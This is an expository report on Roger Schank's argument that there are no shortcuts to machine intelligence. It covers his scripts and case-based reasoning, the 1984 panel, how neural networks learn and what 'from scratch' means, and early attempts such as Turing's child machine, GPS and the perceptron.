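# The "magic-bullet" critique of shortcuts to machine intelligence, and whether learning from scratch can be skipped

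## Background: the ways a machine can come to know something

Roger Schank (1946–2023) was an American artificial intelligence researcher who spent the first half of his career trying to make computers understand ordinary stories. The work convinced him that understanding takes a great deal of knowledge about everyday life. In the 1990s he argued that no clever technique would spare a machine the labour of acquiring that knowledge. In his 1991 essay *Where's the AI*, he called the technique that people hoped would do so a "magic bullet". Whether he was right depends a good deal on what counts as being spared the labour, and therefore on how knowledge gets into a machine.

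### Schank, scripts and the restaurant

Schank taught at Stanford from 1968 to 1973 and at Yale from 1974 to 1989, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Professor Emeritus Roger Schank Passes Away*. He then moved to Northwestern University to set up an Institute for the Learning Sciences, with $30 million over ten years from Andersen Consulting. He criticized the field from within it. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in DT Next's *In memoriam*, remembered him as "required reading" for graduate students of the late 1970s.

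Schank began with translation. Because people can move between languages, he supposed that the mind must hold meanings in a form that belongs to no language, and he tried to build such a form for computers. According to *Language and Memory* (Schank, 1980), his group repeatedly had to add things that a sentence did not contain in order to represent what it meant. "I like books", for example, is partly about reading, though the word is absent. Whole stories were harder to represent. No chain of small logical steps leads from John entering a restaurant to John ordering or paying, yet speakers leave out both because they assume that everybody knows about them.

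Schank's answer was the script, a chain of events that describes how a familiar situation normally goes. The restaurant script in Schank's *Using Knowledge to Understand* (1975) has four roles (customer, waitress, chef, cashier) and four scenes: entering, ordering, eating and leaving. Each action creates the conditions for the next. A program that reads a story matches each sentence to its place in the chain and assumes the events that the story leaves out. If a customer orders a hamburger, for example, the program assumes that the customer has sat down. The script also explains why a story can mention "the waitress" without introducing her. The program needs a way to tell when the script applies, since a sentence about a delivery of fuel oil to a restaurant should not trigger it.

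*Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) presented SAM, a program that used scripts in this way. In one demonstration story, John orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he leaves. The story doesn't mention whether he sat down or paid. When asked whether John sat down, SAM answered "Probably". When asked whether he paid, it answered that he did not, because he was angry about the hamburger.

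Psychological experiments soon cast doubt on the scheme. Bower, Black and Turner (1979) found that people mixed up stories about visits to the dentist with stories about visits to the doctor, which would be hard to explain if the mind kept a separate, self-contained script for each. The result led Schank to question whether there was a dentist script at all. He then proposed that memory keeps particular episodes alongside generalisations at several levels, from dental visits up to getting any organisation to solve a problem for you. Case-based reasoning grew out of this later work. A case-based program solves a new problem by recalling a similar old one and adapting what worked. Given a case of cold soup, for example, it might retrieve the earlier case of the burnt hamburger. The method found practical uses, including a system at Lockheed for arranging aircraft parts in an industrial oven.

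Colleagues counted Schank among the "scruffies" of AI, who expected intelligence to need many different kinds of knowledge and method, untidily combined. The "neats" hoped for a few clean principles, usually drawn from logic. It is disputed who coined the words. In *who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?*, an online discussion by Engelson, Hirst and colleagues (1996), Drew McDermott of Yale credited Abelson, but Dan Fass pointed out that Abelson himself had credited "an unnamed but easily guessable colleague", whom most people take to be Schank. Scruffy programs could rephrase newspaper reports, translate and make up stories, according to Grand Text Auto (2008), a blog on computer fiction and games. A scruffy was always likely to distrust the idea of one technique that does everything, and Schank's criticism of magic bullets may reflect this.

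### The 1984 panel

*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel at the field's American conference in 1984. Drew McDermott opened it by sketching a worst case, "called the 'AI Winter' by some", in which the big government projects fail, the start-ups go under and funding dries up. Schank's own phrase was "dark ages", though popular histories often credit him with predicting the "AI winter", the collapse of interest and money that followed the boom of the early 1980s.

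Schank described how it could happen. Large companies were staffing new AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject. The groups would disappoint, and the companies' presidents would complain to officials near the top of the Defense Department, which paid for much of the research. But he was more bothered that researchers were leaving science to build products. Ten years earlier, a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had warned him that he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he could do it all in ten years. "I haven't done them," he told the audience, and he said that perhaps fifty years would not be enough.

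John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon (no relation to Drew McDermott) doubted Schank's story about angry executives. He thought that customers who find a technology does less than they had hoped usually become better informed and keep paying for what works. The market for specialised computers that ran AI programs collapsed in 1987, which supports the pessimists more than McDermott. But cheap general-purpose workstations played a large part in the collapse, so it does not clearly confirm Schank's story.

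In the discussion, Schank said progress would be slow because researchers had "tremendous amounts of knowledge to put into these systems", or else had to get the systems to learn it on their own. It now makes sense to divide the second of these routes, learning, into two, and to add another route that he left out.

### Four routes into a machine

Suppose that a program must know how a restaurant visit goes.

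People can write the knowledge in by hand. Schank's script is an example, and so is an expert system, a program that applies hand-written rules taken from human specialists. Anyone can read the result and correct a single line of it, but somebody has to foresee every variation. In a cafeteria, for example, nobody takes an order, while in an expensive restaurant the head waiter may want a tip before he finds a table, and some customers put the meal on an account. The restaurant is also only one situation among many. Bower, setting out the theory, says each person knows hundreds of such routines, from riding a bus to asking for directions.

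A program can also learn from examples. Its makers collect many thousands of accounts of meals, and the program adjusts itself until it can predict how each account continues. Nobody writes down a rule that customers pay after eating. Schank thought that people get their scripts in roughly this way. He wrote that children learn them by repeated association, and that somebody who has never been to a football game has no script for one. Programmers wrote the scripts for his own programs. Learning from examples also has a weakness, because speakers leave out what everybody knows, as Schank pointed out. Few stories mention that customers sit down, so the program has to piece such details together from scattered mentions. It may well overestimate how common burnt food is, because a burnt hamburger makes a better story.

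The program can also learn from the results of its own actions, which researchers call reinforcement learning. In a simulated restaurant, for example, it could receive a reward, which is just a number, when it gets fed without an incident. It might take an occupied table and get sent away, or try to leave without paying and get stopped. Over many attempts, it comes to favour the actions that led to reward. It can discover tricks that no example contained, such as ordering dessert with the main course when the kitchen is slow. The method is wasteful, because most early attempts fail and a reward at the end of the evening gives little indication of which of forty actions earned it.

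The remaining route is to take over what another machine has learned. Once a program knows how restaurants work, its owner can copy the file in seconds, and the copy knows as much as the original. A waiter's knowledge can't be copied this way. A new program can also start from the old one's internal state and continue learning, or its makers can train it on the old program's answers to many questions about restaurant visits, a technique called distillation. All these methods require a machine that already has the knowledge, so some machine must first have acquired it by another route.

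Real systems combine these methods. A modern chatbot typically learns first from examples and then from rewards, and its developers may add written instructions.

### How a neural network learns

Most of the learning systems in the rest of this report are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns numbers into other numbers, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights but not the form of the calculation.

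A network with two weights is enough to show the procedure. Let it predict whether a customer pays. The input $x_1$ is 1 if the customer ate the food and 0 otherwise; $x_2$ is 1 if the food came burnt. The network's estimate of the probability that the customer pays is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2)}}$$

The weights start at random values, say $w_1 = -0.4$ and $w_2 = 0.3$. By chance, these values make the network less likely to predict payment when someone has eaten the food.

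In the first story, the food is fine and the customer eats it and pays. The network predicts 0.40 and the right answer is 1, so the error is 0.60. The training program corrects each weight by a small multiple of the error times that weight's input. With a multiple of 0.5, $w_1$ moves from −0.4 to about −0.1, while $w_2$ doesn't change, because nothing was burnt and its input was 0. The network would now predict 0.47 for the same story, which is slightly better but still poor. In the next story, the food is burnt and the customer leaves without eating or paying. The network predicts 0.57 where the answer is 0, and the correction lowers $w_2$ from 0.3 to about 0.01. After a few hundred stories of these two kinds, $w_1$ is well above zero, $w_2$ is well below it, and the predictions are good.

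Large networks do the same thing with billions of weights arranged in layers. The difficulty there is to work out how much each weight contributed to the error, since most of them affect the output only through many later steps. A method with the name backpropagation solves this by starting at the output and applying the chain rule of calculus backwards, one layer at a time. Each weight $w$ then takes a small step in whichever direction reduces the error $L$:

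$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. It has to be small because a correction that improves the prediction for one story may worsen it for another, and the model should learn only the tendencies that many stories share.

A large language model is a network trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Given "John finished his hamburger and asked for the", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the vocabulary holds 50,000 tokens, a network with random weights gives "check" a probability of about one in 50,000. The usual measure of error is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is "check", the error is about 10.8 at the start. It falls to about 0.5 if training raises the probability to 0.6. The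 text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything, and any piece of writing can serve as an example.

What the trained network has learned about restaurants is spread over a great many weights, which also store what it has learned about everything else. Unlike a script, the network has no line stating that customers pay after eating. If the custom changes, nobody can simply replace the old rule, and the usual remedy is more training.

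### What "from scratch" means

Learning from scratch means training a network from random weights, with nothing carried over from an earlier learner. The term describes only the network's starting state, so a network trained from random weights on a million stories about dinners learns from scratch, even though people ate those dinners and wrote the stories.

Pretraining is a long, general first phase of training that produces weights reused for many later tasks. Fine-tuning is further, shorter training of an already trained network on a particular task. For example, a restaurant chain that wants a program to take telephone bookings could fine-tune a pretrained language model on a few thousand transcripts of booking calls. The loop of prediction, error and correction is the same, but the weights already encode a lot about English and meals, so the new examples only have to adapt them. Fine-tuning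 a pretrained network is a common form of transfer learning, which means using what a network learned from one task or body of data to learn another with less data or computation.

The restaurant chain did not have to train its booking program from scratch, because it began with a working model and needed perhaps an afternoon. But the laboratory that built the model began with random weights and an enormous quantity of text, and its computers ran for weeks or months. The claim that pretraining makes it unnecessary to learn from scratch is therefore true only for the chain, and people who argue about shortcuts often switch between the two cases without noticing.

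That slide mixes two questions. The first is whether a machine can become intelligent without anyone or anything having accumulated the knowledge, by any route. The second is whether a particular machine can skip the accumulating because another learner has already done it. A cheap and successful booking program is good evidence that a particular machine can. But it has almost no bearing on whether the accumulation can be skipped altogether, because the months in the laboratory are still part of how the program came to know that customers ask for the check.

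## Schank's argument that there are no shortcuts

Schank made his case against magic bullets in two short pieces. He did not ask in either one whether he meant that nobody can skip accumulating knowledge or only that a particular machine can't. The 1991 essay *Where's the AI* is mostly about software, money and disappointed customers. *Information Is Surprises* (Schank, 1996) is the online version of his chapter in *The Third Culture*, John Brockman's 1995 book of scientists talking about their work. The chapter is looser and bolder, and it contains most of his premises, but nearly all the evidence is in the essay.

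The essay takes its title from a question asked by visitors to Schank's institute at Northwestern, which was building educational software. They liked the demonstrations but asked where the AI was. Schank concluded that they must hold one of four views of AI. Some expected a magic bullet. Others expected an "inference engine", the part of an expert system that applies the rules. Schank thought this was fairly simple software that sellers called the AI because business customers wanted something with that label. A third group held what he called the "gee whiz" view, that AI is whatever no machine has done before, so chess programs and optical character readers stopped being AI once they worked. The fourth view, Schank's own, was that "real AI means a machine that learns", and he accepted the awkward consequence that nobody had built any yet.

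### Two different magic bullets

In 1991, Schank described the magic bullet in two neighbouring paragraphs. He presented the second description as an alternate version of the first, but the two are not very alike.

One proposed shortcut is a machine that makes connections. Its supporters admit that intelligence depends on knowledge and that acquiring knowledge is hard, but they hope to "finesse" the difficulty by making the machine so efficient that it could connect things "without having to explicitly represent anything". Intelligence would then emerge as a byproduct of connections that nobody had anticipated.

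The other is an invention that somebody might make in a garage. Nobody can say what form it would take, but putting it into a computer would make the computer intelligent. Schank attributed this hope to strangers who wrote to him after seeing his name in a magazine, to many venture capitalists and to "possibly some connectionists" (researchers who worked with neural networks). In the 1995 chapter, he discusses only the garage invention and adds journalists to the list of believers.

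The garage invention is easy to mock because it has no content. The connecting machine is at least the outline of a design, and it looks much like a neural network, whose makers do not plan the connections it forms. Schank mentioned the connectionists in the garage paragraph, which is a little odd because the paragraph before it describes them better.

The resemblance is incomplete, though, because the people Schank describes want to avoid acquiring knowledge, while a network acquires it during training, but not as readable rules. It is therefore wrong to complain that the network knows nothing. Critics can still object that it doesn't represent its knowledge explicitly, but this matters only if intelligence requires explicit representation.

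Schank often wrote as if it did, but he had taken a more generous view a few years earlier. Schank and Owens (1987), in *Ten Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, observed that ordinary programs manipulate symbols, while connectionist models manipulate connection strengths and activation levels. They accepted any internal structures that represent ideas and facts according to some consistent scheme. A neural network could in principle meet that condition, so the jokes about garages, even if fair, are a weak argument against neural networks.

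### Thirty man-years for bank messages

Schank's pessimism came from trying to turn a research program into something a customer could use. SAM, the program that answered questions about the burnt hamburger, could handle newspaper stories by 1976, but it was slow and covered only a few domains. In 1978 his group built FRUMP, which skimmed stories for the gist and drew far fewer inferences. FRUMP covered roughly fifty domains and succeeded on about 75% of the stories in those domains.

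A branch of the Defense Department had paid for the work on FRUMP and wanted to use the program. Schank's laboratory hired people to write more knowledge into it. After a year, the program was only slightly more robust, and the sponsor was annoyed.

Schank then started a company, Cognitive Systems, with FRUMP as the intended product. The company instead built ATRANS, a program that reads the messages banks send to arrange international money transfers. These messages are all very similar in content, which makes the domain about as narrow as a language domain can be. ATRANS worked, and by 1991 several international banks were using it and the Coast Guard had a version. It had taken about thirty man-years, not counting the earlier work on SAM and FRUMP, and much of the labour went into details such as the abbreviations of bank names. Schank thought the programmers, too, could fairly have asked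 where the AI was. If each of FRUMP's fifty domains had required the same effort, the total would have been 1,500 man-years, and an adult knows about far more than fifty domains.

Schank told his visitors that the AI is "in the size". Almost all the AI programs of the 1970s were demonstrations on a handful of examples. By his count SHRDLU, a celebrated program by Terry Winograd that responded to English sentences, worked on 31 of them. Anyone could match 31 sentences to 31 responses in a day's programming, so what made SHRDLU interesting was the promise that it would work on more. In Schank's experience, a program for fifty examples is apparently more than ten times as big as a program for five, because the programmer has to account for so many more possibilities. Outsiders imagine that it is about the same size, or perhaps twice as big.

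The number of stories also changes the problem. A grandfather with three favourite stories can get through a lot of conversations, but someone who knows thousands needs a quick way to find the right one. Schank thought that researchers couldn't begin to study how to do this until their programs held enough stories.

All this is good evidence against the belief that a clever program with a little knowledge in it is nearly a product. It is much weaker evidence about machine intelligence in general. Programmers wrote the knowledge into all three systems by hand, so we can infer little from the thirty man-years of work about how much work learning from examples would take. The year wasted on FRUMP is even evidence against hand-coding, which Schank nevertheless recommended in 1995.

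A story in Schank's essay also gives reason for caution about his judgments of what will work at scale. When he arrived at Yale in 1974, a junior colleague had a program that recognised the spoken numbers from one to ten. Schank supposed that it compared each sound with ten stored prototypes, and he decided that it wasn't AI because nobody was going to match each new word against hundreds of thousands of prototypes. By 1991 he conceded that such a program was now conceivable. He still wanted a theory of language understanding to drive speech recognition, but part of his original objection had depended on the limits of 1974 computers.

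### The four premises

The 1995 chapter uses this experience to make an argument about intelligent machines of any kind. Schank did not lay the argument out in steps, but it can be divided into four premises.

One premise of Schank's argument is that intelligence requires a very large body of connected, changeable knowledge. In 1991 he wrote, "There is no intelligence without real, and changeable, knowledge." An encyclopaedia would not meet this requirement, because an intelligent system has to revise what it knows as it goes along. Others had reached much the same view before him. *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, an older paper, reports that after a decade of hopelessly inefficient programs, researchers had concluded that the fundamental problem was representing large amounts of knowledge rather than finding "a few powerful techniques".

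Schank's premise about humans is that "we became intelligent entities by painstakingly learning what we know". His example is a ten-year-old child, for whom learning about the world is arduous.

Schank's acquisition premise is that a machine can get its knowledge in only two ways. Either people put in "all the facts it may need", since it won't mysteriously acquire them on its own, or the machine learns. To learn, it would have to read the *New York Times* every day, ask questions and have conversations. He calls the idea of an intelligent machine that does none of this "dead wrong". In *The Current State Of AI* (Schank, 1983), he had already imagined a program that worked as an editorial writer by reading the news regularly and altering its opinions as the facts warranted. Language models train on far more text than any newspaper has printed, though whether that amounts to reading in his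 sense is a harder question.

The order premise is that each new piece of knowledge must be "lovingly handled in relation to the pieces already in there", with every step following from the others. This premise rests on Schank's view that a learner can learn only things slightly above his present level. His evidence is his own reading. School gave him Dickens in the ninth grade and taught him to hate Dickens, but ten years later he found Dickens interesting. Darwin meant something to him only once he had arguments of his own to compare with Darwin's. These anecdotes all concern one reader, and they have as much to do with interest as with order.

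From these premises Schank concludes that "there are no shortcuts" to an intelligent entity.

### Whether the conclusion follows

The premise that intelligence requires a lot of knowledge doesn't by itself show that there are no shortcuts, because a machine might need an enormous amount of knowledge and still acquire it with little work. Schank needs his other premises to show that acquiring it is laborious.

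The human example alone can't show that there are no shortcuts, because the way people became intelligent shows only that slow learning works. Schank and Owens had called the human mind an "existence proof" of a working intelligence, but an existence proof shows only that something is possible, not how many other ways there are to achieve it. They also remarked that nobody except a psychologist would rush to build a machine that computes by counting on its fingers, and thought that better methods than the human ones undoubtedly exist for some cognitive tasks.

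A defender of Schank could reply that arithmetic is one small task, and that acquiring a whole world's worth of knowledge is different. That may be true, but the defender would still need to explain why the process would be slow for any learner. Much of what slows a child down is particular to children, who are in one place at a time, sleep half the day, and can't copy what another child has learned. Schank also grants in the chapter that people are "set up" to accumulate and index information, so even a child does not start with nothing.

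The order premise is the most promising source of such a reason. If knowledge builds on earlier knowledge, no learner can jump to the end. But learning in a fixed order need not be slow, since a computer may take a million ordered steps in an afternoon. The premise also doesn't obviously apply to a copy, which has every piece in place from the start.

The phrase "no shortcuts" is ambiguous, but Schank's 1995 wording suggests the more demanding claim, that every machine has to accumulate its knowledge afresh. He writes that a machine has to "slowly accumulate information" and makes no exception for machines built after the first.

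In 1991, though, Schank had said nearly the opposite. One of the essay's five pieces of practical advice was that researchers could not keep building each new AI system from scratch forever, and that the second useful system should be easier to build than the first. He conceded that the sellers of expert-system shells, which were expert systems without the rules, had been right about reuse and had "just put the wrong stuff in the shell". He thought they should have sold shells that already held expert knowledge of a domain, so that the next system in that domain would take much less work. Under this plan, a new system would not have to accumulate knowledge that someone had already built up for another.

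The more charitable and much more plausible reading is therefore that someone has to do the work at least once. On this reading, a trained neural network that a stranger downloads and runs is not a counterexample to Schank, even if the file looks like the thing from the garage.

### Learning against stuffing

Schank's own definition of AI raises another difficulty. In the 1983 article he wrote that a program that doesn't learn "is no AI program at all". A program may seem to understand stories in a sophisticated way, he argued, but it loses all credibility when it reads the same story three times in a row without getting bored or even noticing. He admitted that his definition would disqualify most people in the field.

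Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, replied to Schank in the same magazine later that year. Bundy (1983), in *The Nature of AI*, found several conflicting definitions of AI in Schank's article, "enough opinions for four men", and rejected the one based on learning. He argued that someone who tidies up a vague term may exclude a few uses of it but can't ignore what nearly everybody means by it, or he is like Humpty Dumpty, whose words meant whatever he wanted. Bundy also saw no reason to single out learning. He could make sense of the definition only if AI had to aim at a complete artificial person, which would have to learn because people do. But the program would then also have to sing and dance, and by that definition, Bundy argued, there would be no AI for another hundred years.

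Bundy preferred to define the main part of AI as the study of computational techniques with the potential for intelligent behaviour. He argued that researchers should investigate these techniques separately as well as combine them, because a field that built only big integrated systems would "wallow in confusion".

Bundy was right about how people used the word in 1983, but usage has since moved a long way towards Schank, and most of what people now call AI learns from data. Bundy's point about singing and dancing is weaker, because a system could gain its other abilities by learning but not by singing. Schank's definition is stricter than it first appears, though, because it requires a program to change as a result of its own experiences. A chatbot whose weights stay fixed after training would fail that test, or would pass it only for the length of a conversation.

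In his 1995 chapter, Schank wrote that putting in all the facts is "the only way" to give a machine the information it requires. But in 1983 he had written that a program that has to have all its knowledge "stuffed in at the beginning" is not really intelligent. If both statements are literally true, a machine has to be full of facts before it can be intelligent, but filling it with facts disqualifies it. The 1995 chapter is also inconsistent. A few paragraphs after the remark about facts, Schank criticises schools for treating knowledge as a set of facts, and says that people learn about food and wine by eating and drinking, not by memorising rules. It is hard to see why computers should have to learn by a method he thought useless for children.

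The passages fit together better if Schank had two stages in mind. Programmers would give the machine a large stock of knowledge, and the machine would then revise it through experience. Some of his writing supports this. He said in 1983 that AI had to find out what people learn before it could work on learning itself. In 1991 he called the learning view "very long term" and recommended a more modest project for the meantime, collecting and indexing experts' stories so that a program could tell a student the right one at the right moment. The phrase about all the facts would then be a conversational exaggeration.

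Schank later wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (Schank, 2014) that no computer starts out knowing nothing and gradually improves by interacting with people, because it "really isn't possible". He gave little argument for this, but said that people are born with their own wants and that a child's questions come from those wants. If he was right, a machine that begins empty can't become intelligent through conversation, and someone must supply it with knowledge first.

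### His later forecasts

When reporters asked him in the 1970s and 1980s, Schank would say that machines as smart as people would arrive within his lifetime. He explained in *AI?* (Schank, 2008) that this seemed a safe answer because nobody could ever tell him he was wrong. He was already less confident in front of colleagues at the 1984 panel. By 2008 he expected that AI "in the traditional sense", by which he meant machines like us, would not arrive in his lifetime or his grandson's.

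In the 1990s, Schank's reason was how much a machine would have to know. In 2008 he gave a somewhat different reason, that people can't say what they know. They speak properly without knowing how they do it, and they reason unconsciously and think up the explanation afterwards. On this account, expert systems failed because they relied on knowledge that experts could consciously state. The systems also got slower as programmers added rules, while human experts get faster as they learn more. This is a strong objection to writing knowledge in by hand, but a much weaker one to learning from examples, where nobody has to state the rule.

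Schank did expect useful machines with narrower abilities, which he called "specialized intelligences", such as a program for the shipping industry that would know every accident that had ever happened and why. In an interview for *The Call for a Storytelling Computer* (Faggella, 2015), he thought an intelligent teacher was possible within ten or twenty years "if the money is there".

Schank died in January 2023. His 2008 forecast held for his own lifetime, at least by his demanding standard of a machine that resembles a person. The part about his grandson's lifetime can't be judged yet.

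Schank said little about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which came to dominate AI during the 2010s. In *Machines That Think Are In The Movies* (Schank, 2015), he divided AI into attempts to copy humans and "really fast statistics-based computing", and complained that the second was in fashion. His usual target was Watson, the IBM system that played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. One clue asked for the anatomical oddity of George Eyser, a gymnast who won a gold medal in 1904. Watson answered "What is a leg?", but the oddity was that Eyser was missing a leg. Schank concluded that Watson had no idea what an oddity was. IEET's *Why Tech Giants Are Not Pursuing "Intelligent" AI*, an interview with him, mentions deep learning, but the answer it quotes is about search engines. He said that he had worked for years on a more intelligent one and that Google wouldn't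 build it because of the cost.

Schank came closer to the subject in September 2017, in FinTech Futures' *Ten questions for, and about, AI*. He granted that "machine learning works", but he did not think that correlating key words had anything to do with intelligence. He mentions neural networks only once, when he sarcastically quotes an advertisement for a grammar checker. He also listed ten questions that any person could easily answer and no computer could answer well. In one of them, you invite a friend to dinner and he tells you that he has just ordered pizza. What will he eat, and will he use a knife and fork? Forty years earlier, Schank would have written a script to handle this question. Chatbots now answer it easily without anyone having written them a script. Some of his other questions are harder, such as whether he should drive from Florida to New York next week, because a good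 answer depends on knowing who is asking.

Schank's last known statement on the matter is an essay on Watson that he reissued in February 2021, when IBM was retreating from using Watson in health care. Eponymous Pickle's blog post *IBM and AI. An Abandonment of Watson?* (2021) reproduces part of the essay, which FinTech Futures had published earlier as *Cognitive computing is not cognitive at all*. In it he wrote that counting words is what machine learning is "really all about", and the FinTech Futures version ends with a warning that another AI winter is coming soon. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a large language model, the year before the reissue, but the passage on the blog is still about key words and search. ChatGPT came out about two months before Schank died, and he seems to have published nothing about it. He might well have called it word counting on a larger scale, but that is a guess.

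## Techniques that were expected to make machines intelligent

Schank's premise is that intelligence needs a very large body of connected, changeable knowledge. If he is right, a clever technique should generally do well on small problems, where there is little to know, and then stall until somebody supplies the knowledge. This more or less happened several times. But his picture of the people who believed in magic bullets fits the history less well. Several of the best-known techniques came from researchers who knew that knowledge was the hard part, and the press or the sales department often left this out.

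### Turing's child machine

More than forty years before Schank's essay, the British mathematician Alan Turing estimated how much work it would take to program a mind by hand, decided it was too much, and recommended learning as the quicker way.

The estimate comes from the paper in which Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, where a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He guessed that a machine could play well with about $10^9$ binary digits of storage, or half of what he reckoned the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contained. He himself wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty workers would therefore need

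$$\frac{10^9}{60 \times 1000} \approx 16{,}700 \text{ days},$$

which is fifty years if they take about one day off in eleven and never throw anything away. That makes 3,000 person-years. "Some more expeditious method seems desirable," he wrote.

Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so the part people had to program might be small. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try a different design. Turing compared this process to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a suitable change, while evolution depends on chance mutations.

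Turing sketched a machine that would learn from reward and punishment in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*. Its table of instructions was mostly blank. When the machine came to a blank entry, it acted at random and recorded the choice provisionally. A "pain" signal erased the provisional entries, and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. By 1950 he had taught a child machine a few things, but he admitted that his teaching method was "too unorthodox" for the experiment to count as a real success.

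Turing also explained why rewards and punishments alone would teach poorly. The amount of information they give a pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. His example was a child learning the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. A good guesser of English needs very roughly one yes-or-no answer per letter, so the poem's forty short lines would take something like a thousand answers. Turing concluded that the teacher also needs an "unemotional" channel, such as a language for giving orders. He considered building in a complete system of logic, with a store full of definitions and propositions, in which case the machine would not start out nearly blank.

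None of this is a magic bullet in Schank's sense, because Turing assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. He hoped to save the programmers' labour, but the machine would still have to learn. He also disliked filling a machine with answers. In a 1951 talk quoted in *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024), Turing said that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do well on any range of tests but would give itself away by repeating the same mistakes. He thought it would be cheating, "almost on a par with having a man inside the machine", to arrange its education so that it was bound to end up with a structure chosen in advance. Schank made much the same complaint in 1983 about programs with their knowledge stuffed in at the beginning.

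Most AI researchers nevertheless spent the next few decades programming by hand. In his lecture slides on Turing's paper, the British machine learning researcher Muggleton labels this approach "1960s-1980s AI" and notes that it needs "prohibitively large human resources".

### The General Problem Solver

Researchers after Turing hoped to build machines that needed less knowledge. If one method of reasoning worked for every subject, people would have to program it only once. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the best-known program of this kind, the General Problem Solver (GPS). *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958), which describes GPS, is dated 30 December 1958.

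GPS worked by means-ends analysis. The program compared the current state with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked up an operation that tended to reduce differences of that kind. If the operation couldn't be applied yet, making it applicable became a new goal, which the program handled in the same way.

A small exercise in logic shows the procedure. Let $P$ stand for "there is fish", $Q$ for "there is chicken" and $R$ for "the kitchen is open". GPS has to turn

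$$R \land (\lnot P \Rightarrow Q) \quad\text{into}\quad (Q \lor P) \land R.$$

In words, it starts from "the kitchen is open, and if there is no fish there is chicken" and has to reach "there is chicken or fish, and the kitchen is open".

GPS detects that $R$ is on the left in one formula and on the right in the other. Its table lists a rule for differences of position, which swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or". The swap gives $(\lnot P \Rightarrow Q) \land R$. Now the left-hand parts differ, because one contains an "if" where the other has an "or". GPS tries a rule that converts between "and" and "or", but the left-hand part would have to contain one of these already. GPS rejects the goal of producing one as no easier than the goal it came from. Another rule, which rewrites "if A then B" as "not-A or B", applies immediately. The two negations cancel, and GPS has $(P \lor Q) \land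 R$. Only the order of $P$ and $Q$ is still wrong, so GPS uses the swapping rule again and stops. A summary for students of instructional design, *General Problem Solver*, reproduces the program's trace, which has sixteen numbered goals.

GPS's clever step is to reject a goal that leads back to the same difficulty. A program that tried every rule on every formula would soon produce too many formulas to handle.

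Simon and Newell, who developed heuristic programming, announced in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) that there were now "machines that think, that learn and that create". They expected that within the foreseeable future such machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. They also predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty.

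By the time George Ernst and Newell published a book about GPS in 1969, it could handle only eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi and the puzzle about getting missionaries and cannibals across a river. For each task, somebody had to describe the objects, list the operations and specify which differences mattered. In the logic exercise, people had told GPS that swapping the sides of a formula changes position. Means-ends analysis can't discover that fact by itself, and in such a small world, it is a large part of what there is to know. Even in a restaurant, there are too many possible actions for anybody to list with confidence.

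In *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines*, Waltz (1988) recalled that when he was a graduate student in the late 1960s, virtually everyone in AI accepted this kind of guided search as the mechanism of thought. It suited the computers of the time and the psychologists, who had people talk through their reasoning as they solved puzzles. But users gave these programs their problems, and the programs had few actions to choose from. Waltz couldn't see how a system that could face an immense range of situations would find suitable goals by searching.

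By the mid-1970s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had distinguished a "power" strategy from a "knowledge" strategy in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* quotes. Followers of the power strategy look for an improvement that will help with any subject, such as a better search method or a new kind of computer, while followers of the knowledge strategy look for better ways to express and use particular knowledge. Minsky and Papert favoured the knowledge strategy, and suggested that a very intelligent person's general methods of thought might differ little from a child's.

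GPS is the closest thing in this history to a magic bullet that serious researchers believed in. Simon and Newell thought a few general methods could solve a very wide range of problems, but they never supposed the methods could work without knowledge of the task. They took some pride in separating the methods from that knowledge, so that a user could switch to a different kind of task without rewriting the problem solver.

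### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, offered a machine whose designers didn't have to write the knowledge down at all. His perceptron was an early neural network. In its simplest form it has inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a weight for each, and a threshold $\theta$. The output $y$ is 1 ("yes") if

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n > \theta$$

and 0 ("no") otherwise. A trainer shows it an example whose right answer is $t$, also 0 or 1. The weights and threshold then change as follows:

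$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + (t - y)\,x_i, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - (t - y).$$

This rule corrects the weights in the same way as in the network that predicted whether a customer would pay, but takes a full step instead of half of one. It changes nothing when the answer is right. If any set of weights gives the right answer to every example, the rule is guaranteed to reach such a set after a finite number of corrections.

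The United States Navy, which paid for the perceptron research, presented it to reporters in July 1958. After about fifty trials, an IBM computer simulating a perceptron learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to be able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". According to the same report, perceptrons would in time recognise people, translate speech instantly and perhaps explore other planets.

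The Navy and the newspapers were mostly responsible for presenting Rosenblatt's invention as a magic bullet in 1958, though he gave them some encouragement. The newspaper also reported him promising the first device to think as the human brain does. But in *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), he complained that the press had gone at the story like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and wrote that his programme was mainly concerned with how brains might work, rather than with inventing devices for artificial intelligence.

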